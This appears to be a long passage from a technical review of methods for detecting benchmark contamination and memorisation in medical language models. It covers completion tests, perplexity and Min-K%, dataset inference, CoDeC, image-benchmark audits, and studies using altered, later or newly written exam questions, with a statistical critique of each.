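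In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide the error rates needed to judge such a test. They removed one option at random from MedQA and MedMCQA questions and asked models to supply it. This is slightly easier than TS-Guessing because the missing option is sometimes the correct answer. The table shows how often four models produced the missing option's exact text.

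| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA1-Chat-7B, not fine-tuned on either benchmark | 2.80% | 6.04% |
| LLaMA3-Instruct-8B, fine-tuning data undisclosed | 6.45% | 14.22% |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on these benchmarks | 9.35% | 20.99% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on these benchmarks | 15.02% | 18.10% |

Training on the questions clearly helps, but models without known exposure also succeed fairly often. LLaMA1 is the cleaner comparison because its fine-tuning data are public and contain neither benchmark. However, it is an older and weaker model, so its success rate may underestimate how well a good model can guess. LLaMA3-Instruct's rate may be an overestimate, since nobody outside Meta knows whether it had trained on the questions.

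A single correctly restored option is weak evidence that a model has seen the question. On MedQA, Med-LLaMA3 restored options correctly 2.3 times as often as LLaMA3-Instruct and 5.4 times as often as LLaMA1. If these ratios apply to a model that has seen one in ten questions, one correct answer raises the probability that it has seen that particular question from 10% to between 21% and 37%. The test is more useful for a whole benchmark, where an auditor can compare a model's success rate with its rate on new questions of similar difficulty.

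### How much medical models recite

Li and colleagues also measured how much text medical models reproduce after different kinds of training. Some models had gone through continued pretraining, in which developers train a general model further on articles, guidelines or hospital notes. Others had been fine-tuned on exam questions or patient records. The researchers knew what each model had trained on.

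Each model received the start of a training text and wrote up to 500 more tokens. The main measure was the share of texts for which the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens exactly. Other measures included a stricter limit of 50 tokens and looser tests for similar wording and meaning. The looser tests found up to twice as many possible cases. The table gives the 30-token results when the model saw only the first 50 tokens.

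| Training data | Trained model | Share reproduced | Comparison model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron-7B | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron-70B | 21.78% | 1.23% |
| PubMed abstracts | Meditron-7B | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| MIMIC-III hospital notes | Me-LLaMA-13B | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| MedQA | Med-LLaMA3-8B | 4.20% | 3.10% |
| MedMCQA | Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.19% | 0.07% |
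| Yale inpatient records | Med-LLaMA3-8B | 4.63% | 0.00% |

The comparison model for the Yale records is the same medical model before fine-tuning. For everything else, it is a general model from the LLaMA family. Med-LLaMA3 had trained on the MedQA exam questions three times, yet it reproduced a run of text from only 4.2% of them, barely more than the general model did. The rate for MedMCQA was close to zero, partly because its questions are so short that the first 50 tokens can cover the whole question.

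Med-LLaMA3 nevertheless restored 15% of the missing MedQA options. Fine-tuning seems to leave traces of the answer options that a test for long verbatim runs misses. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning differs from continued pretraining because it uses shorter texts and a different training objective.

Repetition also affects what a model can recite. Meditron recited guidelines far more often than abstracts, but much of the guideline text it recited was boilerplate. The researchers read 400 of the 50-token runs from guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc. A practice question that appears on dozens of websites is probably easier to recite than one that appears once.

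The length of training can matter even more. The original release of PMC-LLaMA-13B, another medical model, reproduced runs of text from 18.2% of MedQA questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on the same benchmarks, and their version did so for 3.0%. They suspect the original developers trained theirs for too long. A completion test would make the original release look far more contaminated, although both versions were trained on MedQA.

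Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. After fine-tuning on exam questions, Meditron-7B's 50-token rate on guidelines fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. A developer who builds a medical model on top of a general one should therefore assume the medical model may keep any test questions the general model had memorised.

The Yale records provide a rare check for false matches because they came from a hospital's private files, which the models could hardly have trained on before fine-tuning. Given the first 50 tokens of each record, the models reproduced no 30-token runs before fine-tuning. Given the first 500, Med-LLaMA3 reproduced such runs for 8.8% of the records before fine-tuning and 30.5% afterwards. Hospital notes contain many set phrases, and a longer opening probably gives the model more wording to copy or imitate. Longer openings therefore reveal more memorised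 records but also produce more false matches, which an auditor can count only by testing a model that has not trained on the records.

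## Statistical tests based on word probabilities

Training raises the probabilities a model gives to the words in its training text, even if the model cannot recite that text. Researchers who can read these probabilities can check whether a benchmark's wording is suspiciously predictable to the model. Such tests have not worked well on medical benchmarks so far. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three of them on 25 models whose training data they knew, and only 201 of the 335 results were correct. Even the most accurate test missed all seven medical models that had trained on MedQA's train split.

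### Perplexity and Min-K%

Researchers call this approach membership inference, because the auditor infers whether a text was a member of the training data. The auditor feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, so the model does not have to write anything.

Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

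perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, and low values suggest that the model has seen the test items.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed testing whether a model has seen a text by looking only at the text's least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, and a seen text is less likely to. Their Min-K% score is the average log probability of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text. They found that *k* = 20 worked best.

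The table shows invented probabilities for one sentence, treating each word as one token.

| Word | Model that has not seen the sentence | Model that has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| takes | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| lisinopril | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| for | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| high | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| blood | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pressure | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| and | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| smokes | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| daily | 0.10 | 0.30 |
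| **Perplexity** | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| **Min-20%** | −3.57 | −1.75 |

With ten words, Min-20% uses only "lisinopril" and "smokes". It ignores "pressure", which almost any model would predict after "high blood".

Both scores give the right result here, but they go wrong on formulaic text. Suppose a model gives the ten words of "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step" the probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.99, 0.97, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.99, because exams use this phrase so often. Its perplexity is 1.7 and its Min-20% score is −1.61, so it looks more "seen" than the sentence the second model had actually seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data. A textbook case of appendicitis would probably cause the same mistake.

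Short questions also make detection harder. Pal and colleagues report that MedMCQA questions average about 13 tokens, so Min-20% would use only two or three tokens per question. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved with longer texts and larger models, and the shortest texts they tested had 32 tokens.

### Why one question is rarely enough

Researchers usually evaluate these tests by AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for perplexity on WikiMIA, a test set they built from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages were several years old, and the unseen ones dated from 2023 or later, after the models' training.

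The dates guarantee that the model has not seen the newer pages, but they also make the two groups differ in content. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, repeated the test on Wikipedia text that the developers of the training data had split into a training part and a held-out part. The AUC fell to about 0.5. Min-K% still distinguished the held-out text from the newer pages with an AUC of 0.7, although the model had seen neither, because it was detecting the age of the text. Newer papers, including *Gap-K%* (2026), still report results on WikiMIA.

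Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked more widely whether the assumptions behind such tests hold. They reviewed 50 papers, sorted the assumptions into eight types and tested three of them:

- A seen text has higher token probabilities than an unseen one.
- The actual next token in a seen text is usually among the model's top few predictions.
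- The model's predictions are less spread out when the text is familiar.

For each dataset, the comparison used up to 1,000 seen texts and up to 1,000 unseen ones from the same source. On data from pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from general text, every assumption gave results close to guessing, with average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 across the datasets.

The results were more mixed for fine-tuning data. Perplexity distinguished seen from unseen texts with an AUC of 0.99 on one dataset used to train BioMistral-NLU, a medical model, and 0.59 on another. Average perplexity was 1.4 for seen texts and 3.0 for unseen texts in the first dataset, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 in the second. An auditor who did not know the training data could not tell in advance which case applied.

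When Fu and colleagues also compared seen texts from one field with unseen texts from another, the results depended mainly on which field had the more predictable language. From their own and earlier experiments, they concluded that six of the eight assumptions can fail. They left the other two untested because these depend on very specific conditions.

### Dataset inference

A signal too weak to classify one question may still show up across a thousand. Suppose seen texts score 0.15 standard deviations higher than unseen ones on average. The AUC for single texts is then only 0.54. But if an auditor compares the averages of *n* seen and *n* unseen texts, the difference measured in standard errors is

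*z* = 0.15 × √(*n* / 2)

This is 1.1 for 100 texts on each side and 3.4 for 1,000. With 1,000 texts on each side, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 2,500 comparisons.

Maini and colleagues built dataset inference on this idea. The auditor needs a suspect set and a reference set that the model has certainly not seen, and divides each in two. For every text, the auditor computes 52 membership scores, including perplexity, Min-K% and comparisons with slightly altered versions of the text. The auditor then fits a linear regression on the first half of the data to find the combination of scores that best separates suspect texts from reference texts, and uses a *t*-test on the second half to check whether the combined score still differs between the two sets. Maini and colleagues repeat this with ten random divisions and treat a combined *p*-value below 0.1 as evidence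 that the model was trained on the suspect set. Their formula for combining the results is strict, since each division needs a *p*-value of about 0.01 to reach that threshold.

The method was tested on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. With 1,000 texts, it detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of them. It raised no false alarms when the models had seen neither of the two sets being compared.

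The method has three requirements. The suspect and reference questions must come from the same distribution, differing only in exposure. The reference set must be private, so that it can't have leaked into training. The auditor also needs the model's token probabilities. Violating the first requirement is especially dangerous because the regression will fit any detectable difference between the sets. If the suspect questions are older, easier or differently worded, the *t*-test may give a significant result even if the model was never trained on them.

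The obvious reference for checking a benchmark's train split is its test split, provided that the test split has not leaked too. Checking the test split is harder because the auditor needs unpublished questions from the same writers, which an exam board might have but a researcher who downloads MedQA does not.

Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't need them. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how its output on the rest changes. In the paper's experiments, the output changed more for data the model had originally been trained on than for new data. The test works only if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

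### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a test that needs no reference set. CoDeC measures an item's average log probability twice, once on its own and once with another item from the same benchmark in front of it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item should help by showing the usual format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The score is the share of items whose probability falls:

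CoDeC score = items that become less probable / all items

Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, one below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as unclear. On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, so they do not mean that CoDeC can identify individual questions.

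CoDeC assumes that items from the same benchmark help a model that hasn't seen them predict one another. If a benchmark is very varied, an added item is mostly noise, and even unseen data can score up to 60%. The test also assumes that the model handles ordinary text normally. GPT-OSS 20B, which was heavily optimised for chat and reasoning, scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and start a conversation. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent in training can also lower the score of a dataset the model has seen.

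A high score also does not prove that the model saw the benchmark itself. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, MMLU questions it had not seen also scored high. They consider this useful because they want to detect training on closely related data, but it is a false positive for an auditor checking whether a model saw particular items. A model trained on thousands of USMLE-style questions could score high on MedQA without having seen any of the test items.

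### The tests on medical models

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference and CoDeC on datasets the size of ordinary benchmarks. They also tested post-hoc dataset inference, in which a small language model generates the reference set by completing the beginnings of real texts. The auditor then compares the generated endings with the real ones. Generated text differs from real text regardless of what the audited model has seen, so the method checks whether that model's probabilities separate the two better than their wording alone does.

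The table shows how many results were correct, counting unclear CoDeC scores as wrong.

| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc version | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three general benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, MedQA and MedMCQA | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, their fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
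| **All** | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Of the 28 medical cases, 14 were test splits, which Zarzecki and colleagues counted as unseen. Labeling every case "not trained on this" would therefore have been correct half the time. Dataset inference did only slightly better, and CoDeC did worse.

The seven medical models were versions of MedGemma, Meditron3, Meerkat and Neeto. Dataset inference never flagged a test split, but it missed 10 of the 14 train splits.

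| Model | MedQA train split: *p*-value | MedQA train split: CoDeC score | MedMCQA train split: caught by dataset inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.17 | 0% | No |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.25 | 0% | Yes |
| Meditron3 8B | 0.69 | 66% | Yes |
| Meditron3 9B | 0.98 | 29% | Yes |
| Meerkat 7B | 0.48 | 71% | Yes |
| Meerkat 8B | 0.99 | 65% | No |
| Neeto 8B | 0.83 | 52% | No |

None of the MedQA *p*-values is below 0.1, and none of the CoDeC scores reaches 80%. MedGemma's scores of zero are surprising because Google states that it trained the model on MedQA.

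### Why the tests missed MedQA

Zarzecki and colleagues blame small benchmarks and differences between train and test splits. The two problems probably affect MedQA and MedMCQA differently.

MedQA's creators split its questions at random, so the two splits should be about as similar as dataset inference requires. The signal was probably too weak. The design needs 250 questions from each split for the regression and about 1,000 more from each for the *t*-test. Together these use almost all of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. If training had raised the combined score by only 0.05 standard deviations, 1,000 questions per split would give a *z* of 1.1, which is far from convincing.

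The way developers fine-tune models may also weaken the signal. Fu and colleagues point out that the opening tokens of a fine-tuning example often serve as a prompt, which the model reads but does not learn to predict. On the dataset where perplexity worked well for BioMistral-NLU, the AUC was 0.99 over the first 200 tokens but only 0.63 over the first 50. If a developer trains a model to predict only the answers to MedQA questions, the model may not assign much higher probability to the patient cases. Zarzecki and colleagues did not test this explanation.

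MedMCQA has the opposite problem, because its train split contains mock questions and its test split contains real ones. The regression could learn to separate mock questions from real ones, and the method would then indicate training whether or not it had happened. The four detections in the table are correct, but they may reflect this difference between the questions rather than training. A good control would be the same comparison on models never trained on MedMCQA.

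Dataset inference did produce such false alarms elsewhere in the study. It flagged the train splits of MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of OLMo 2, although none had been trained on either. It also flagged one dataset for all five Polish base models, although their developers used it only at a later stage of training.

The post-hoc version failed mainly because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator of reference text. A classifier given only the wording could distinguish real endings from generated ones with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9, so a model's prior exposure to the real texts could add little to the distinction. When Zarzecki and colleagues used reference sets from a generator trained on far more text, that AUC fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and the number of correct results on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 of 32. No medical benchmark has enough questions to train such a generator.

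CoDeC could not tell one split from another. For Neeto, it gave 52% on MedQA's train split and 51% on the test split. Model size also affected the scores. All three OLMo 2 models had trained on the same set of school maths problems, but CoDeC gave them 86%, 56% and 17% on it, from smallest to largest. A large model could therefore appear uncontaminated despite having trained on the benchmark.

Zarzecki and colleagues also examined Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose training data are not fully public. Dataset inference flagged the maths benchmark's train split for every family except Gemma 3, from which the researchers inferred that Google had probably not trained Gemma 3 on it. That conclusion seems too strong, because the method failed to detect MedQA all seven times.

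### How much contamination a test could detect

A result of "no evidence" can mean that a benchmark is clean or that the test is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for telling these apart. Let *m* be the number of items and *e* the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest share of seen items that it would detect 80% of the time is roughly

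smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

To measure *e*, they further trained a small model on four copies each of 200 questions from a general reading benchmark and compared it with a model trained without those questions. Exact copies gave an *e* of 1.01, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with shuffled words 0.44. Training on the answers alone gave −0.01, which is no detectable signal. The table applies these values, and the weak signal of 0.15 from the earlier example, to two medical benchmarks.

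| Signal | *e* | MedQA test split (1,273 items) | MMLU Professional Medicine (272 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.01 | 7% | 15% |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 10% | 22% |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 16% | 34% |
| Weak signal | 0.15 | 46% | undetectable |

With the weak signal, the statistical test would not reliably detect contamination until almost half of MedQA's test items were in the training data. Even complete contamination of Professional Medicine would fall just below the threshold for reliable detection.

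These figures are probably optimistic. Real training data may contain a question only once among trillions of words, and the formula assumes a reference set much larger than the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues also found the formula unreliable for small samples. In nine trials, they used it to choose the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection, and the actual chance was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the test on items known to be seen or unseen worked better. For a closed model, an auditor usually has no such items and so cannot measure *e*.

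### Medical questions with images

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, show how much a control can change the result. They audited models that answer questions about medical images, using four detectors:

- An image search looked for close matches to benchmark images among 1.85 million figures from medical articles.
- An order test checked whether a model's scores favoured the published order of the questions over 10,000 random orders.
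- A tail test looked for answers that were much more probable for one model than for the others, using a variant of Min-K%.
- An overlap test checked whether different models had the same 25 most predictable answers.

The main audit covered the models InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. The controls were BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two general models with no documented training on medical image questions. The researchers also ran the image search on 2,000 paintings and 2,000 ordinary photographs, and it flagged none of them.

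The tail test and the overlap test failed as standalone evidence. On SLAKE-En, a benchmark of 1,061 questions, the tail test flagged about 24% of the answers for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, and 20% for BLIP-2. All three models had the same 25 most predictable answers. The results for the first two models looked like a sign of shared training data until the researchers added BLIP-2.

The false alarm came from comparing each model with the median of the others. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL had very low scores throughout SLAKE-En. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision scored high, but each was compared with two low scorers and only one high scorer, so the median was low and both looked suspicious. Adding BLIP-2, another high scorer, raised the median to halfway between the low and high scores, and the largest gap fell from about 3,400 to 1,700. The flagged answers were mostly short ones such as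 "yes", "no" or the name of an organ, which are easy to predict without having seen the question.

The image search and the order test were more reliable. The table shows their results, with a range where two versions of the image search disagreed. The researchers added MedGemma as a fifth model for OmniMedVQA, which is a public copy of a larger benchmark.

| Benchmark | Images flagged | Models flagged by the order test |
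|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 0.9–4.9% | None |
| SLAKE-En | 4.2–19.8% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| PathVQA | Almost none | LLaVA-OneVision, but also BLIP-2 |
| OmniMedVQA | Not tested | All five, but not BLIP-2 |

Xu and colleagues inspected all 20 flagged SLAKE-En images. Nineteen showed the same view of a different patient, such as another frontal chest X-ray, and one was a possible duplicate. Models did not consistently assign higher probabilities to the correct answers for flagged images than to those for other images. The overlap therefore shows that the benchmark and the articles contain similar images, but gives little reason to think that models had memorised them.

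The researchers recommend VQA-RAD as the safer benchmark and advise treating the OmniMedVQA copy as contaminated, but the evidence against OmniMedVQA is weaker than it looks. They could redraw the random question orders from saved scores for each question without rerunning the models, so the test seems to measure how easy and hard questions are arranged in the file. A benchmark that groups similar questions could therefore produce a positive result even if the models had never seen it, which is how the researchers explain the PathVQA result. The OmniMedVQA signal disappeared when they sorted the questions by an arbitrary code, but that would happen whether the signal came from contamination or from grouping.

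Most of the evidence of exposure rests on BLIP-2's clean result on OmniMedVQA, where it was the only control. On PathVQA, InstructBLIP was also clean, and only BLIP-2 showed that the test had raised a false alarm. A single clean control is therefore not enough to rule out the same problem on OmniMedVQA.

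## Testing models on altered, later and newly written questions

A model that relies on remembered questions should do worse when someone alters them, or when it gets questions it cannot have seen. Models often lose 20 to 40 percentage points on altered medical questions, but much of that loss seems to come from new formats that would make the questions harder for anyone. Models have scored about as well on later exams and newly written questions as on older published ones. However, those comparisons were too weak to rule out a modest benefit from memory.

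### Two reasons for a lower score

When a model scores lower on a changed set of questions, the drop has two parts:

drop = benefit of memory that the change removes + effect of the change on difficulty

A model's scores on original and altered questions are not enough to tell how much of the drop between them comes from memory. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original questions and 70% on altered ones. If an equally capable model that had never seen the questions would have dropped from 85% to 70%, memory explains 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 come from the alteration, which may have introduced an odd format, a harder task or a mistake.

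The drop can also miss some of the benefit of memory, because some changes, such as shuffling the options, leave a memorised answer usable.

### Replacing the correct answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known medical example. It took a sample of 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In a question about a newborn with an inward-turning foot, for example, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions remained. Six models, all since superseded, answered both versions of these questions.

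| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text and table assign the drops to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini differently. The rows above follow the text, which matches the figures for GPT-4o and Claude in Dolan (2025), *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

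The altered version sets a different task, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions because the medicine has not changed. An exam question usually asks for the best of several options, so a solver can answer by comparing them. To choose "None of the other answers", the solver has to be sure that every other option is wrong. If a model correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. Doctors would presumably lose points on the altered version too, but none took the test.

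Memory doesn't obviously explain the drop either. The new option replaced the correct one, so a model that had memorised the letter would still get the question right. A model that could recall the word "Reassurance" could infer the new answer from its absence. The change mainly hurts a model that can recognise the right option but not recall it, and that recognition can come from medical knowledge as well as from an earlier copy of the question.

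The ranking of the models does not suggest memorization either. In Shao and colleagues' completion test, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B both reproduced benchmark wording far better than OpenAI's models did, yet here DeepSeek-R1 lost the least accuracy and Llama the most. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost less than the other four, perhaps because they were better at checking each option. But with only 68 questions, each question is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

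### The Polish exams

A much larger study found similar drops and looked for contamination. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on more than 38,000 questions from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. They altered about two thirds of the questions. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.5 points on the English versions and 31.0 on the Polish ones. The table shows its results on the English version of the medical final exam, which every medical graduate must pass to practise in Poland.

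| Alteration | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| List every true statement, without a choice of ready-made combinations | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| Select every correct answer, without options such as "A and B are correct" | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Replace the correct option with "None of the answers is correct" | 89.0% | 57.0% |

These changes make the questions harder even for someone who has never seen them. One question gives three statements about the complications of chemotherapy and asks which are true. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A student who knows that statement 3 is false can rule out all but "1, 2" and "2 only". Both include statement 2, so she only has to decide whether statement 1 is true. In the altered version, she has to judge all three statements.

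Lasik and colleagues gave six models the Data Contamination Quiz, in which a model has to pick a question's original wording from among paraphrases. They used 200 questions each from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The models should not have seen the 2026 questions, yet the estimates for that year were not significantly lower. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the estimated share of seen questions was 17.0–24.5% for 2015 and 12.5–23.5% for 2026. For Qwen3.5-35B, it was 8.6–9.5% for 2015 and 9.6–10.5% for 2026.

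The 2026 results look like false positives. When Golchin and Surdeanu tested the quiz on general texts that the models had not seen, their estimates were only 2–5%. Medical wording may make the original questions easier to spot, in which case the estimates for 2015 and 2020 are not evidence of exposure. But Lasik and colleagues note that the final exam repeats questions, sometimes in slightly different words, so the models may have seen some of the 2026 questions in earlier exams.

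They also searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 final exam. Of the 194 pages they retrieved, 169 contained the question or a close equivalent, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. Many of the rest seemed to come from paid revision sites that show the question and hide the answer. For the specialist exam, which fewer people take, they found no page with both the question and the correct answer.

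These figures give a rough limit on how much memory could have helped. Qwen3.5-122B scored 87.1% on the Polish-language final exam. Suppose it had memorised the answers to 36 of every 194 questions, or 18.6%. It would then have answered 84.1% of the others correctly, and by the inflation identity memory would have added

0.186 × (1 − 0.841) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points, assuming that the memorised questions were no harder than the rest. The model lost 30.8 points on the altered questions from this exam. The search may have missed many answers, since a developer could have collected them from behind a login. But even if the model had memorised the answers to half the questions, the same calculation gives only about 13 points. Most of the drop must have another cause.

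Testing a model with a single altered format can be misleading. When "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right option, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish final exam but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's tendency to choose that option in Polish.

Scores can also change a lot when the questions stay the same. Meditron3-70B, another medical model, averaged 16.8% with an earlier prompt that contained a sample answer. It averaged 55.8% with a simpler prompt and its output restricted to valid answers. This 39-point difference is larger than any drop in Bedi and colleagues' experiment.

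### Seven versions of the same question

Testing several formats helps to show which change causes the trouble. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, prepared seven versions of 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU and gave them to 11 models. Besides the original, there was a version that:

- moves the correct option to position D
- removes the option letters
- replaces the letters with Roman numerals
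- asks for the three incorrect options
- replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options"
- removes the options altogether.

GPT-5-mini, the best of the 11 models, averaged 84.4% across the seven versions but answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly in all of them. Cocchieri and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can have high average accuracy and still answer unreliably. But most of the gap comes from one version. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% when "None of the provided options" was correct, and between 80.8% and 90.6% on each of the other six. Its score for all seven versions therefore couldn't have been higher than 64.1%. Of the questions it got right in that version, it got about nine in ten right in every other version too.

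The smaller changes are more useful for detecting memorisation. If GPT-5-mini had memorised only the answer letters, it would have done badly when the correct option was always moved to D. It did not do badly, so memorised letters cannot explain much of its score. It could still have memorised the wording of the answers, which stays the same when options are moved or relabelled.

### Questions from after the training cutoff

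Researchers can avoid altering questions by comparing a model's accuracy on exams published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. The model may have seen the earlier questions but not the later ones, so a sudden fall in accuracy at the cutoff would suggest that it relied on memory.

Comparing a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff works only if the two sets are equally difficult. Reused questions can hide a drop in accuracy, because an exam published after the cutoff may contain questions the model has already seen. New medical guidelines can cause a drop even if the model never memorized any test questions, because it has not learned the new facts. The published cutoff may also apply only to the main training text, while later fine-tuning used newer material.

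Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) relied partly on this method in *PersianMedQA*, a benchmark of 20,785 questions from Iranian residency exams held between 2011 and 2024. After searching the web for some of the questions, they concluded that there was "limited or no data leakage". They took a comparison of accuracy by exam year as further evidence.

The search covered fewer than 50 randomly chosen questions, and the "vast majority" had no exact match. Even if none of 50 questions had matched, up to about 6% of the benchmark, or more than 1,200 questions, could have had matches online. An exact search can also miss scanned papers and copies that use the Arabic forms of some Persian letters. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues say in their methods that the questions don't come from easily crawlable websites, but in their ethics statement they say the exam papers are publicly released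 after each exam and have circulated widely in commercial study materials for over a decade.

In the comparison by year, the models did about as well on the 2023 and 2024 questions as on most older ones. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues state that these questions came after the cutoffs of most of the models they tested, but they don't list the cutoffs. OpenAI gives a cutoff of June 2024 for GPT-4.1, the most accurate model in the study, so the 2023 questions and perhaps some of the 2024 ones came before it.

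Comparing scores across years cannot detect memorisation if every question is older than the model's training cutoff. A model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly without having seen them, but has memorised half of each year's paper, would score 90% every year. Its scores would be as steady as those of a model that had seen none of the questions. The test therefore doesn't work for MedQA, which was released in 2020, before the cutoff of every current model.

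Even with the right cutoffs, a modest effect would be hard to detect. The test split has 5,236 questions, or about 374 per year. For a model with 83% accuracy, comparing the last two years with the other twelve would reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. A model that could already answer 80% of the older questions would gain about four points on them by memorising a fifth of them.

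Differences in difficulty between years add to the uncertainty. Model scores fell in 2020 and 2021, which Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues attribute to harder exams during the pandemic. That is plausible, but unusually easy exams in 2023 and 2024 could equally have hidden a fall in model scores. Human candidates' average scores for each year would help settle this, but the paper gives only one human baseline, 75%, for the whole benchmark.

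The Polish study has a better range of dates because it includes exams from 2026. Lasik and colleagues found no consistent decline in model scores for recent years on the English versions of the medical and dental finals. This is some evidence against a large benefit from memorization, although repeated questions could have hidden a smaller one.

High scores can also make this test uninformative. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025, 793 questions in all. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 97.2% correctly, making about 22 mistakes. If the two exams contributed equal numbers of questions and every mistake was on the 2025 exam, its scores on the two exams would differ by less than six points.

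### Newly written questions

A private set of newly written questions allows a cleaner comparison, because the model cannot have seen them. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 questions from a published revision book and 50 they had written for the study. Each model answered every question in English and Turkish. The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones.

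The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than five points as negligible. The 90% confidence interval ran from 4.1 points in favour of the published questions to 1.3 points in favour of the new ones, so they concluded that the accuracies were equivalent. But the models answered 97.0% of the new questions correctly, so they could have scored at most three points higher on the published ones. Even if they had memorised every published answer, the difference would probably have been within the five-point margin.

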